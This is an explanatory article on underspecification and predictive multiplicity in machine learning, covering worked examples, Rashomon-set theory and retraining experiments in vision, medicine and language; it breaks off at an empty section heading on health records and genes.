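# Underspecification and predictive multiplicity: why equally accurate trained models behave differently

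## What it means for a trained model to be underspecified

A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many different models that do equally well on the ordinary test but behave differently in other situations. A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model's outputs fit a set of examples, and developers then score the model on other examples they held back. Training also involves chance, because the weights usually start at random values and the examples arrive in random order. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) point out in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that developers often treat two models with the same score as equivalent. This is unsafe when the score doesn't capture everything that matters about a model, which is often the case.

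A small grammar experiment shows how two such models can behave differently. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained language models to turn statements into questions. Two rules work on simple sentences. A model can move the first auxiliary verb (a word such as "does") to the front, or it can follow the actual rule of English and move the main clause's auxiliary. The researchers designed the question examples and the ordinary test so that both rules always gave the same output. They then tested the models on sentences where the rules give different outputs, such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." The first-verb rule turns this into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", while the correct rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

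Qin and colleagues trained 50 models on each of several data mixtures, changing only the random seed within a mixture. A model scores 100 percent on the ordinary test with either rule, so that test could not distinguish the models. When 10 percent of the examples in a mixture favoured the first-verb rule, the models that settled on stable behaviour scored either near 100 percent or near 0 percent on the new sentences, so models with the same code, training data and ordinary test score had learned opposite rules. Other models never settled, and their accuracy on the new sentences swung up and down during training while their ordinary score held steady.

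A *pipeline* is everything that determines how developers train and validate a model except the random seed: the data, the architecture, the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) and the settings. A *run* is one execution of a pipeline and yields one trained model. The *random seed* is the number that determines a run's random choices, such as the initial weights, the order of the data and which parts of the network dropout switches off during training. An *in-distribution test* evaluates a model on held-out data from the same distribution as its training data. *Distribution shift* is a difference between a model's training inputs and the inputs it receives in use.

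A pipeline is *underspecified* when it can return many models with equivalent in-distribution test performance but different behaviour elsewhere. The pipeline includes validation as well as training, so a developer who adds a grammar test to validation, and discards every model that fails it, has changed the pipeline and may have fixed the problem for that kind of sentence. Underspecification is therefore always relative to what a pipeline checks. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, describe it as a gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind and the ones the pipeline enforces.

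Developers cannot always list in advance the rules a model might learn. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small models to classify strings of parentheses. Two rules fit the training data equally well, one that counts the parentheses and one that checks that they nest properly. All the models reached at least 99 percent accuracy on ordinary strings. On new strings, most followed one of the two expected rules to some degree, but a small group applied a third, which looks only at the first symbol. That rule mislabels half of the negative examples in the ordinary data, so these models can only have been relying on it for the new strings.

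### A worked example with two features

Two inputs, x1 and x2, are enough to show the mechanism. The model predicts w1·x1 + w2·x2, with weights w1 and w2. The true answer is y = x1, so x2 is irrelevant. But x2 happens to equal x1 throughout the training data, so the prediction reduces to (w1 + w2)·x1, and every pair of weights with w1 + w2 = 1 fits the data perfectly. These pairs are also perfect on the in-distribution test, because x2 equals x1 there too.

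The pair that training returns depends on the starting weights. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. With squared error, the change to w1 depends on the average of (prediction − y)·x1, and the change to w2 on the average of (prediction − y)·x2. Since x1 and x2 are equal in every training example, each step adds the same amount to both weights. Their sum moves towards 1, and their difference, w1 − w2, stays at its starting value.

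Two training runs start from different random weights. The first starts at (0.6, −0.2), where the sum is 0.4. The sum has to rise by 0.6, and each weight gets half of the increase, so the run ends at (0.9, 0.1). By the same arithmetic, the second starts at (−0.2, 0.6) and ends at (0.1, 0.9). Both models then receive x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, a kind of input that never occurred in training and for which the right answer is 1.

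| | Starting weights | Final weights | In-distribution error | Prediction at (1, 0) | Error at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | (0.6, −0.2) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Run B | (−0.2, 0.6) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If the weights sum to 1, the prediction minus the true answer is w2·(x2 − x1), which is zero whenever the two features agree, whatever the value of w2. A larger test set of the same kind would not help, because a million examples with x2 = x1 provide no more information about w2 than one does.

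The example is a special case of a general result about linear regression with more weights than the data can determine. *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* (2018) argues that gradient descent ends at the perfect solution closest to the starting weights. *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent* (2018) gives the same result for stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each example. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) explains that training does not change the part of the starting weights that the data do not constrain, which in this example is the difference w1 − w2. The exact arithmetic does not carry over to deep networks, because they are not linear and the path from their starting weights to their final weights is much harder to trace.

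The problem is visible even without training, because the data give only one equation, w1 + w2 = 1, for two unknowns. Another training example with x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and y = 1 would add the equation w1 = 1, and every run would then converge on the correct weights (1, 0). *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), the preprint of the D'Amour study, likewise compares underspecification to a system of linear equations with too few equations to determine a single solution.

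### Near-optimal sets and conflicting predictions

The two runs above end at two points on a line of perfect solutions. The pair (5, −4) is also on that line, and its error at (1, 0) is 4, although no run that starts with small weights would end there. The *near-optimal set* contains every model h whose in-distribution error exceeds that of a reference model h0 by at most a chosen tolerance ε, so that error(h) ≤ error(h0) + ε. It includes models that a given pipeline would rarely or never return. Researchers also call it the Rashomon set. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, call it the ε-level set and measure the error on the training data, which they consider reasonable for the simple models they study.

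Marx and colleagues studied a different consequence of having many good models. *Predictive multiplicity* occurs when models in the near-optimal set give conflicting predictions for the same individual case, which can happen without any distribution shift. In their example, 100 points lie at the four corners of a square, 25 at each, with positive labels at two opposite corners and negative labels at the other two. No straight line separates the positives from the negatives, and a line can get at most three corners right. Four different lines achieve this 75 percent accuracy, each getting a different corner wrong. Any two of them disagree on 50 of the 100 points, and no point receives the same label from all four. If the points were loan applicants, every applicant's result would depend on which of the four lines the lender used.

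Underspecification, by contrast, concerns how models behave outside the ordinary test, and it can exist even when they agree on every ordinary case. Runs A and B give identical answers to every in-distribution input because both have perfect scores there, and two models can label the same case differently only if at least one of them is wrong. Predictive multiplicity therefore requires some errors on ordinary cases. It matters most to the person whose application or diagnosis is at stake, while underspecification matters most to whoever has to predict how a system will behave when conditions change.

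Many real pipelines are underspecified. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen took BERT, a language model already trained on general text, and trained it further 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the initial weights of the final classifying layer and the order of the examples. In-distribution accuracy stayed between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. But accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent on sentences with subject and object swapped, where the correct answer is that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor".

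The models also showed some predictive multiplicity on the ordinary test cases. On average, two models agreed on the label for 93.1 percent of them, which McCoy and colleagues reasonably call a high level of consistency. But of the 9,815 cases, all 100 models were right on 6,526 and all were wrong on 526. On the remaining 2,763, more than a quarter of the test, some runs produced the correct answer and others did not.

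### When every run fails in the same way

Some failures under distribution shift have causes other than underspecification. In a variant of the two-feature example, x1 is a noisy measurement of the true answer, while x2 matches the answer exactly in the training data because of an accident of data collection. The weights (0, 1) then give a lower error than any other pair, and gradient descent reaches them from any starting point. If the accident does not recur when the model is used, every run fails on the same inputs by the same amount.

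D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, which arises from a mismatch between the training data and the setting where the model will be used. In one of their examples, photographs of skin lesions often show surgical ink around lesions that a doctor already suspects, so a model can lower its error by using the ink as a sign of cancer. Better optimisation makes this problem worse because the ink does predict the label in the training data.

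In a structural failure, a model that behaves better in use scores worse on the test, so someone has to change the data or accept a lower score. In an underspecified pipeline, a better model is available that would score just as well on the test, but nothing in the pipeline selects it. Retraining with new seeds can expose underspecification, because the resulting models behave differently from one another, but it cannot expose a structural failure.

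Agreement between runs is also weak evidence that they learned the right rule, because a pipeline can consistently produce the same wrong answer even when the data leave the question open. In the grammar experiment, when Qin and colleagues left the more complex sentences out of the training data, all 50 runs failed to learn the correct rule. The correct rule fitted the data as well as the first-verb rule did, so this was not a structural failure like the skin-lesion case. Something in the way these models learn led every run to the first-verb rule.

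### Where the terms come from

The idea is older than deep learning. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) described it in an essay on the two cultures of statistical modelling and named it the Rashomon Effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories. His simplest example was a regression that may use any five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and many of the resulting equations have nearly the same error, but each implies that different variables matter. He also reported training a small neural network 100 times from new random weights and finding 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

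Breiman was worried about explanation. If many models fit equally well, a scientist should not rely on any one of them to explain how nature works. Marx and colleagues extended the concern to decisions, since a model that screens loan applicants affects people even if nobody interprets it, and they devised ways to measure how much equally accurate models conflict. The D'Amour study (preprint 2020, journal version 2022) extended it to behaviour in deployment, with retraining experiments in vision, medicine and language. D'Amour (2021) admitted in *Revisiting Rashomon*, a later comment on Breiman's essay, to noticing only after the project was over that the essay already included a small version of the experiment.

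D'Amour finds that underspecification grew over the last decade even as models became more accurate, because the gains came from ever larger and more flexible models with more ways to succeed on a test. Greater accuracy might have been expected to reduce the problem, since a model that imitates nature closely enough would have to work the way nature does. Recent results fit D'Amour's view. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) retrained a speech-recognition system with six seeds. Error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on familiar recordings, but by up to 8.57 points on a different collection.

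### Why it matters for approving a model

An approval often covers one *frozen model*, a single set of trained weights that developers test, submit and deploy without further change. Much of the supporting evidence, however, is about the pipeline that produced the model, including where the data came from, why the developers chose the design, and how well the same method did in published studies. If the pipeline is underspecified, this evidence does not settle how the frozen model behaves. In the two-feature example, a complete and accurate description of the data, the model and the optimiser fits run A and run B equally well, so it leaves open whether the error at (1, 0) is 0.1 or 0.9. The in-distribution test result is evidence about the frozen model itself, but only for inputs like those in the test. To find out whether the approved model is run A or run B, an assessor would have to inspect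 its weights or try an input on which x1 and x2 differ. A related problem arises when researchers compare single models. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), a simulation study on medical imaging, adds seed-to-seed variation to the statistics and finds that this raises the amount of evidence needed to claim that one model outperforms another.

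## Theory: why equal test scores leave other behaviour undetermined

In the two-feature example, the training data fixed the sum of two weights but left their difference to chance. The same can happen in models scientists use for real forecasts, even when the model describes the world correctly.

### An epidemic forecast from early data

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues simulated an epidemic with the SIR model, a common basis for forecasts. It divides a population of N people into those who are susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R). Two numbers govern the course of the disease: the transmission rate β, and D, the average number of days that a person stays infectious. The number of infected people changes at the rate

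dI/dt = β·(I/N)·S − I/D

where the first term is new infections and the second is recoveries. Early in an epidemic almost everyone is still susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the equation reduces to dI/dt = (β − 1/D)·I. Infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and early case counts reveal only that difference.

A disease with β = 0.35 and D = 10 grows at 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25 a day. A disease with β = 0.75 and D = 2 grows at 0.75 − 0.50, which is also 0.25 a day. In both cases infections double about every 2.8 days. A model with either pair of values would pass an in-distribution test, which here means predicting held-out days from the same early period.

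The forecasts separate once the supply of susceptible people runs down. Infections peak when dI/dt = 0, which happens when S/N = 1/(βD). Epidemiologists call the product βD the basic reproduction number, R0. It is the number of people one patient infects when everyone is susceptible. To find the height of the peak, divide the equation for I by the equation for S, which is dS/dt = −β·(I/N)·S. Time drops out, leaving dI/dS = −1 + N/(R0·S). Integrating from the start of the epidemic, when S/N is about 1 and I/N about 0, gives I/N = 1 − S/N + ln(S/N)/R0. Putting in S/N = 1/R0 gives the share of the population infected at the peak:

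peak share = 1 − (1 + ln R0)/R0

| β | D (days) | Early growth per day | R0 | Peak infected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 10 | 0.25 | 3.5 | 36% |
| 0.75 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 6% |
| 2.75 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 1.1 | 0.4% |

In a city of a million people, the first two rows give peaks of about 356,000 and about 63,000 people infected at once. The third row is biologically odd, since patients would recover in under ten hours, but the early data do not rule it out. D'Amour and colleagues also found parameter pairs that fitted the observed infections identically but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. They fitted the model by gradient descent, and the forecast depended on the starting value of D. Drawing that value from a different distribution also changed the spread of forecasts. The spread across runs is therefore a poor measure of uncertainty about the epidemic, because it partly reflects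 the choice of starting distribution.

More early data would help only slowly. By the time one person in a thousand is infected, growth has fallen to about 0.2495 a day in the first case and 0.2478 in the second, and noise in case counts would easily hide that difference. Outside information helps much more. Epidemiologists estimate D from data on the course of infection in patients and β from data on social contacts, and either estimate, combined with the growth rate, determines the other parameter.

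### Two random networks with the same risk

The epidemic model has only two parameters. Neural networks often have more parameters than training examples, which makes some underspecification unavoidable. D'Amour and colleagues studied this case in a simplified network that is easy enough to analyse exactly, the random-feature model. It has one hidden layer and makes the prediction

f(x) = θ · σ(Wx)

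Here x is an input with d numbers, and W is a table of random weights with one row for each of N neurons. The function σ is nonlinear and acts on each neuron separately. One example is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts only θ, the weights that combine the neurons into a prediction. W keeps its initial random values, so each draw of W corresponds to a random seed.

If there are more neurons than training examples (N > n), many choices of θ fit every example exactly. Minimum-norm interpolation picks the one whose squared weights have the smallest sum. For example, if the only requirement is θ1 + θ2 = 1, it picks (0.5, 0.5). Gradient descent starting from θ = 0 reaches the same solution, so training adds no randomness, and two networks trained on the same data differ only because their W differs.

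The analysis builds on earlier work by Mei and Montanari to give a formula for the in-distribution risk, meaning the average squared error on ordinary inputs. For very large networks, the risk depends on the ratios between N, n and d, on σ and on the size of the target function, but not on which random W was drawn. Each neuron's weights are random, but the randomness averages out over thousands of neurons, much as the share of heads settles down over thousands of coin tosses.

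The averaging settles how large the errors are, but it doesn't settle where they fall. Suppose two networks have the same risk r, and call their errors on a given input h1 and h2. Since the networks' predictions differ by h1 − h2, the average squared difference between them is

average of (h1 − h2)² = 2r − 2 × average of h1·h2

When the networks have few neurons relative to the data, the left side is small, so the two networks make nearly the same predictions. The left side rises quickly as neurons are added and is fairly close to 2r over a wide range of sizes. The last term must then be close to zero, which means that the two networks' errors are almost uncorrelated.

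Someone can exploit this by adding the same small vector x0 to every test input. Suppose the correct answer is a linear function of the input, b·x. The shift changes the correct answer by b·x0 and the network's output by v·x0 on average, where v is a vector that depends on W and θ. This adds (b·x0 − v·x0)² to the risk. If x0 points along the part of v that is at right angles to b, the correct answers stay the same but this network's outputs change. A network with an independent draw of W has a different v, and its outputs barely change under the same shift.

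In simulations with 80 input dimensions, such a shift roughly tripled the risk of the network it was aimed at and hardly changed the risk of an independent one. Averages over 50 repetitions agreed with the formulas. The shift was small in each input, so it would be hard to notice by looking at the data.

The formulas are exact only in the limit where N, n and d all go to infinity with their ratios fixed. They also assume inputs spread evenly over a sphere and a linear target without noise. The most important restriction is that the shift was chosen to harm one particular network. A shift of the same length in a random direction would on average add only 1/d as much risk as one in the worst direction, or 1/80 in the 80-dimensional case. The result therefore shows that a network can have a weakness that equally good networks do not share, but it gives no reason to expect ordinary changes in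 the data to expose it.

The analysis has some connection to real networks. The weights of a very wide network can change so little during training that the network behaves like a linear model on features fixed by its starting weights, which is known as lazy training. Those starting weights then correspond to W. The analysis does not cover networks that learn substantially new features during training.

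### A ceiling on disagreement

When two classifiers disagree on a case, at least one of them is wrong, so the share of cases on which they disagree cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. If both have error e, the limit is 2e. Marx and colleagues prove this with the triangle inequality, treating the two models' predictions and the true labels as three points. For a reference model with error e and any other model in its near-optimal set, whose error is at most e + ε, the limit is 2e + ε.

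With only two possible labels, two models that each have error e disagree on exactly 2e − 2c of cases, where c is the share that both get wrong. Disagreement is greatest, at 2e, when the models never make the same mistake. The four lines on the square reach this maximum, which for them is 50 percent.

Real models tend to share many mistakes. Marx and colleagues examined a dataset from COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to predict reoffending, on which the best linear classifier had a training error of 32.7 percent. A classifier with an error at most one percentage point higher could disagree with it on up to 66.4 percent of people. An exact search over all linear classifiers within that tolerance found that the largest disagreement was 17 percent, which is a lot of people but only about a quarter of what the bound allows.

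The bound means that two models with 1 percent error each can disagree on at most 2 percent of cases, but only on the distribution where those errors were measured. After a shift, both models have new error rates, and the old rates limit the new ones only under some assumption about the shift. Suppose that no kind of input becomes more than k times as common in use as it was in the test. Then neither the error nor the disagreement can grow more than k-fold, so with k = 10 the limits are 10 percent error and 20 percent disagreement. If some inputs in use could never have appeared in the test, as in the grammar experiment, no finite k exists and this limit no longer applies.

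Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad conclude in *Predicting is not Understanding* that, without additional assumptions, developers cannot use in-distribution performance to choose the model that will do best on shifted data. Similarly, bounds on a frozen model's failure rate hold only for the distribution the test cases came from.

### The size of the near-optimal set

The bound limits how far models in the near-optimal set can disagree, but does not show how many there are. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, proposed measuring this with the Rashomon ratio, the share of all models in a class that belong to the near-optimal set. It is a ratio of counts for a finite class and a ratio of volumes for models with continuous weights.

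In linear regression, the near-optimal set is an ellipsoid around the best-fitting weights (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026, *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*). The ellipsoid is long in the directions that the data constrain weakly, which increases its volume. In the two-feature example, it extends infinitely along the line w1 + w2 = 1.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr themselves point out a serious weakness of volume. A model that uses both age in years and age in days can divide its weight between them in infinitely many ways without changing any prediction, so the volume can grow while behaviour stays the same. One alternative is to count distinct patterns of predictions on the dataset. This works well for studying predictive multiplicity, but it doesn't help with underspecification, because runs A and B from the two-feature example would count as one model.

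A small ratio does not mean that there are few good models either, because the ratio can fall while the number of good models grows, if the number of bad ones grows faster. On all 52 datasets that Semenova, Rudin and Parr tried, making the model class more complex reduced the error at first, then the error levelled off and the ratio fell. They were mainly interested in large ratios, which they regard as good news because if many models are accurate, some of them are probably also simple, fair or easy to interpret.

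*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) attributes the large ratios often found for data about people to labels that are inherently hard to predict, such as whether someone will commit a crime within two years. Noisy labels widen the gap between training and validation performance, and a sensible analyst responds by choosing a simpler class of models. Good models make up a larger share of a simpler class, which the paper proves for decision trees under certain assumptions. For ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, it proves that adding random noise to the inputs directly increases the ratio.

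They also bound the average disagreement between distinct prediction patterns in the near-optimal set. If e is the lowest training error in the class and ε the tolerance, the average is at most

2(e + ε)(1 − e − ε) + 2ε

With a tolerance of one percentage point, the ceiling is about 13 percent when e is 5 percent and about 45 percent when e is 30 percent. A higher ceiling does not prove that there is more disagreement, and Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that they have no lower bound. They therefore tested this by flipping up to a quarter of the labels in 12 datasets and listing the near-optimal decision trees each time. The number of trees rose on average, and disagreement tended to rise too, except on two datasets where it stayed about the same.

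Evidence that correcting noisy labels reduces disagreement is weaker. Haghighat and colleagues corrected labels that conflicted strongly with the average prediction of a collection of good models, but this alone did not consistently reduce disagreement. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) holds that noise in the world causes the effect, which goes further than these experiments allow. Noise is clearly one cause, but the near-optimal set is also large in the two-feature example and the random-feature model, neither of which has noise in its labels.

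Recent work has made the Rashomon set easier to compute, at least for simple models. Researchers usually set the tolerance at 1 to 3 percent of accuracy, according to *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025). Listing every decision tree within that margin still takes immense memory and time, even when the trees are small. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that regularly recovers almost all of them with a small fraction of the memory and time.

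A model can also be near-optimal on the available data without being near-optimal in the population. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) gives a theorem for recovering the population's set of near-optimal models from a finite sample. *Model Selection and Averaging* (2026) uses the data to construct an inner set that contains only models that are near-optimal in the population and an outer set that contains all of them, at a chosen level of confidence. The sizes of these sets are lower and upper limits on the number of near-optimal models, and they hold for every tolerance at once. The limits cover only candidate models specified in advance.

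Nobody can list the near-optimal set of a large neural network in this way. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) instead counts the near-optimal models that particular training procedures reach, and uses the count as a proxy for the full set. Such a sample can understate how much near-optimal models disagree. When Marx and colleagues also trained 1,100 classifiers on the COMPAS data by varying the penalties in a standard method, the largest disagreement they found was 7 percent, compared with 17 percent in the exact search.

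### From possible models to likely ones

Even with a complete list of near-optimal models, we would not know which ones training produces. Teney and colleagues trained networks on images made of four tiles, showing a handwritten digit, a vehicle, a piece of clothing and a house number. In the training data every tile indicated the correct label, so a model could succeed by using any of them, but ordinary training produced models that relied on a few pixels of the handwritten digit. These models scored about 99 percent when only that tile was informative and about 50 percent, no better than guessing, when only one of the other tiles was. To get models that used the other tiles, the researchers added a penalty that forced the models to differ, because varying the random starting weights alone was not enough.

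The near-optimal set can therefore be much more varied than the models a developer would get by changing the seed. Even a set that looks small by volume may contain two models that behave in opposite ways on an important input. Theory can establish that such models exist and explain why the ordinary test does not separate them, but it does not show how large the differences are in practice. The tripled risk in the random-feature model depends on the length of the shift, since doubling the length would quadruple the added risk, and the 2e bound gives only a maximum. Researchers have to train models repeatedly with a real pipeline and measure how much they differ.

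## Retraining experiments in vision, medicine and language

D'Amour and colleagues retrained models on six kinds of task, changing something that should not matter, usually the random seed. They confirmed that the resulting models had nearly the same in-distribution score, then gave every model the same stress tests, which check requirements that the ordinary test does not.

Any two models will differ a little on any test, so the researchers compared the spread of stress-test scores with the spread of ordinary scores. They also checked whether the ordinary score predicted the stress-test score, because if it did, developers could find the better models by choosing the highest scorers. Finally, they checked whether the differences were systematic. A model that relies more than another on a particular cue will make mistakes on a whole class of inputs, whereas scattered mistakes on unrelated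 inputs may be due to chance.

Some of the stress tests break the score down by subgroup, such as patients with a particular skin type. Others use inputs from a new source, such as a camera not used for the training data, and others change one detail of an input and measure how the output changes.

| Task | Models compared | What differed between them | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects in photographs | 50 | Random seed | Corrupted images; objects in unusual settings |
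| Detecting diabetic eye disease | 10 | Random seed | A camera type absent from the training data |
| Identifying skin conditions | 10 | Random seed | Accuracy for each skin type |
| Language tasks | 100 per task | Seed of pretraining (5) and of fine-tuning (20 for each) | Misleading sentences; links between gender and occupation |
| Predicting acute kidney injury | 15 | Random seed and type of network cell | Altered timing and choice of laboratory tests |
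| Scoring genetic risk | 1,000 | Choice among interchangeable genetic variants | A different population |

These experiments are the original evidence for underspecification in practice, with models that are old and small by current standards. The figures come from the 2020 preprint of *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, and the 2022 journal version covers the same fields.

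### Photographs

The largest set of neural networks in the vision experiments was 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The researchers trained them on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and changed only the seed between runs. Accuracy on the ordinary test images averaged 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On pixelated versions of the same images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points.

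The standard deviation of accuracy was about 20 times as large on some corrupted images as on the ordinary test. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, was several hundred times as large. D'Amour and Heller's statement that accuracy varied by orders of magnitude more is therefore true of the variance but not of the standard deviation. They found a similar pattern in BiT-L, a much larger model that its developers had first trained on 300 million images. Only the final stage of training varied in that experiment.

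A short calculation shows that the pixelation result is systematic. Suppose that whether a run gets one image right has nothing to do with whether it gets the next one right. The standard deviation of accuracy across runs is then

√(q / 2n)

where n is the number of test images and q is the average share of images that one of two runs gets right and the other gets wrong. Under this assumption q cannot exceed one half, which is its value if every answer is a coin toss. For the 50,000 images in the ImageNet test, the standard deviation could then be at most 0.22 points. The measured 2.4 points is more than ten times that, so the results on many pixelated images must rise and fall together. Some runs are simply better than others at handling pixelation.

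On the clean images, by contrast, two runs chose different labels for an average of 16 percent of the photographs, or 8,000. That means q is at most 0.16, and unrelated disagreements would produce a standard deviation of up to 0.13 points. The measured standard deviation was 0.11 points, so unrelated disagreements are enough to explain the small spread in ordinary accuracy.

The runs disagreed far more on ObjectNet, a set of photographs showing everyday objects from odd angles and in unexpected places. Pairs of runs gave different labels for 51 percent of those images. Part of the increase reflects lower accuracy, because two models that are both wrong can give different wrong labels out of hundreds. Even so, the label for such a photograph often depends on the seed.

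### Medical images

The eye-disease models looked for signs of diabetic damage in photographs of the retina. The test data came from five types of camera, one of which did not appear in the training data. D'Amour and Heller report that the AUC of the ten runs varied more on the new camera than one would expect from their ordinary scores. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher risk than a randomly chosen healthy one.

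D'Amour and colleagues also compared the calibration of two of the runs by plotting predicted risk against actual disease for each camera. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 30 percent of the eyes to which it assigns a 30 percent risk are diseased. The two models had nearly identical curves on the four familiar cameras and clearly different ones on the fifth. A clinic that used the fifth type of camera and referred everyone above a fixed risk could therefore refer quite different numbers of patients depending on the seed. The AUC might not reveal this because it depends only on the order of the risk estimates, so halving every estimate would leave it unchanged. The comparison shows that such a difference can occur, but two runs are too few to estimate how often.

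The evidence from skin images is weaker. Overall accuracy was stable across ten runs, while accuracy for particular skin types varied more. But the differences were only weakly significant, and small subgroups produce a larger spread by chance. Suppose one of two runs is right and the other wrong on 20 percent of images. By the formula above, unrelated disagreements alone would give a standard deviation in accuracy of about 0.4 points in a test of 5,000 images and 2.2 points in a subgroup of 200. The published plots for the eye and skin models show every spread as a multiple of the spread on the full test, so a small subgroup would look unstable even if the seed had no particular effect on those patients.

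Laypeople trained by dermatologists estimated the skin types from old photographs, and D'Amour and Heller warn that some of these labels may be wrong. They also describe both pipelines as research precursors to medical products, and say the team deliberately validated them only on randomly held-out images. Regulated medical devices undergo further checks, including clinical validation. The experiments therefore show what testing on held-out images misses, but provide little evidence of how much variation remains in a device that has passed the other checks.

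### Language

McCoy and colleagues had run the same kind of experiment on language a year earlier, with the 100 BERT models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They cite precedents in artificial tasks, including work by Weber and colleagues (2018), who trained 50 models to replace symbols in a sequence. All 50 scored above 99 percent on the ordinary test, but their accuracy on one set of unusual sequences ranged from close to 0 to over 90 percent. McCoy and colleagues wanted to know whether this would also happen with natural text that nobody had designed to be ambiguous.

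The stress test, HANS, contains sentence pairs for which three shortcuts give the wrong answer. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. The runs varied most on pairs where this shortcut fails.

| Construction | Example of a conclusion that does not follow | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The chef thanked the pilot, so the pilot thanked the chef | 0% | 66% | 19% |
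| Prepositional phrase | The chef by the pilot saw the guests, so the guests saw the pilot | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | The guests saw the chef who the pilot hired, so the chef saw the pilot | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Conjunction | The guests saw the chef and the pilot, so the chef saw the pilot | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | The chef was helped by the pilot, so the chef helped the pilot | 0% | 4% | 1% |

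Guessing would score 50 percent, so even the best runs did not master these sentences, and the average run did worse than guessing. Every run failed on passives. On the other four constructions, scores varied far too much between runs to be explained by independent errors on individual sentence pairs. HANS has 1,000 pairs of each kind, so independent errors could produce a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points. The measured standard deviation for swapped subjects and objects was 17 points.

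The runs that scored better on these pairs had learned, to some extent, to tell valid conclusions from invalid ones. A run could also score well on them merely by rarely labeling any conclusion as valid, but results on the rest of HANS largely rule this out. When the conclusion did follow from a sentence with the same words, all 100 runs were right at least 93 percent of the time.

Later work on the same models supports this reading. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding by Juneja and colleagues (2022), who tested which of the models could be connected by a path of intermediate weights along which the training error stays low. The models fell into separate groups, or basins, with high error between them. These groups were essentially the same as those formed by dividing the models according to whether they used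 the word-overlap shortcut. McCoy and colleagues had earlier suggested something similar, that training has many equally good stopping points and that the starting weights and the order of the examples determine which one it reaches.

All 100 models started from the same copy of BERT. McCoy and colleagues conjectured that repeating BERT's pretraining, its original training on general text, would increase the variation. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times, then fine-tuned (further trained) each copy 20 times for each task. The inference models again had similar ordinary scores but varied much more on HANS, and the ordinary score was a poor guide to which models did well on HANS.

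Another test measured how far the models relied on gender stereotypes. In one task, models scored how similar in meaning a sentence about, say, a nurse was to the same sentence about a woman and then about a man. The researchers repeated this for many occupations and checked whether the gap between the two scores followed the share of women in each job. They ran a similar test on models that work out which person a pronoun refers to. How closely the outputs followed the employment statistics depended on the seed, and the pretraining seed had a significant effect. Most developers download a pretrained model and never repeat pretraining, so they would not see this part of the variation even if they fine-tuned the model many times.

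Similar results appear with other models and tests. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, trained several language models ten times each and tested them on a dozen stress sets. Because scores on small tests vary more by chance, they multiplied each standard deviation by the square root of the number of examples in the test. After this correction, the scores of BERT's smaller version still varied about 11 times as much on HANS as on the ordinary test. The largest difference was for the larger version of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, whose scores varied 27 times as much on questions about numbers as on the ordinary test.

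Difficulty alone did not cause the instability. One of the sets consists of the harder examples from an ordinary test, and for most models the corrected spread on it was close to the ordinary one. The unstable sets had something else in common, which Zhou and colleagues identified by splitting the variance of accuracy into two parts:

variance of accuracy = (sum of the variances of single answers + sum of the covariances between answers) / n²

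The first sum measures how unreliable the individual answers are, and the second measures how much they change together. The second sum contributed much more to the variance on the unstable sets. Many stress sets use a few templates with different words filled in, so a model that changes its answer to one example tends to change its answer to hundreds.

A thousand sentences with subject and object swapped are close to a single question asked a thousand times, so the 66-point range between the best and worst runs partly reflects how the test was built. If one sentence pair in a thousand had this form in actual use, that difference would change overall accuracy by less than 0.07 points, so the spread on a narrow stress test is poor evidence about how often a model will fail in use. But we would also expect answers to change together if the runs had learned different rules, and the spread is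 good evidence about whether a model has a particular ability.

### Health records and genes

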